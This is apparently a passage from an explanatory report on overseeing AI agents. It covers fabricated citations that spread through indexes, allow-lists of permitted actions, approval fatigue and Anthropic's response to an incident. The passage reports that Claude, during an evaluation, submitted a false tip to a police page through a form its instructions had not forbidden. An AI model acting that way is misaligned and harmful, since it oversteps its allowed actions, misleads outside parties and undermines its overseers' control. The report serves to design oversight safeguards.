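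A source is independent only if the model's errors haven't already reached it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of nonexistent works that appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Their method treats a title as real if several papers cite it, so it would accept an invented title that enough papers had cited. Finding a title in an index is therefore weaker evidence that the paper exists than opening it, and only reading the paper shows whether it supports the claim.

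*Limiting untested actions.* Before the false tip, Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because any action its author overlooks stays blocked. For example, a model could read pages and draft text freely but need a person's approval to send anything.

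Approval also takes attention, and in the study by He and colleagues, humans approved about half of the pull requests without comment. People may stop looking closely if they have to approve every small step, so it makes sense to save approvals for actions that affect outsiders or can't be undone, and to let the model make mistakes where they stay contained. Anthropic responded to the incidents by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. If the model had written the same false tip on an offline copy of the police page, nobody would have received it.
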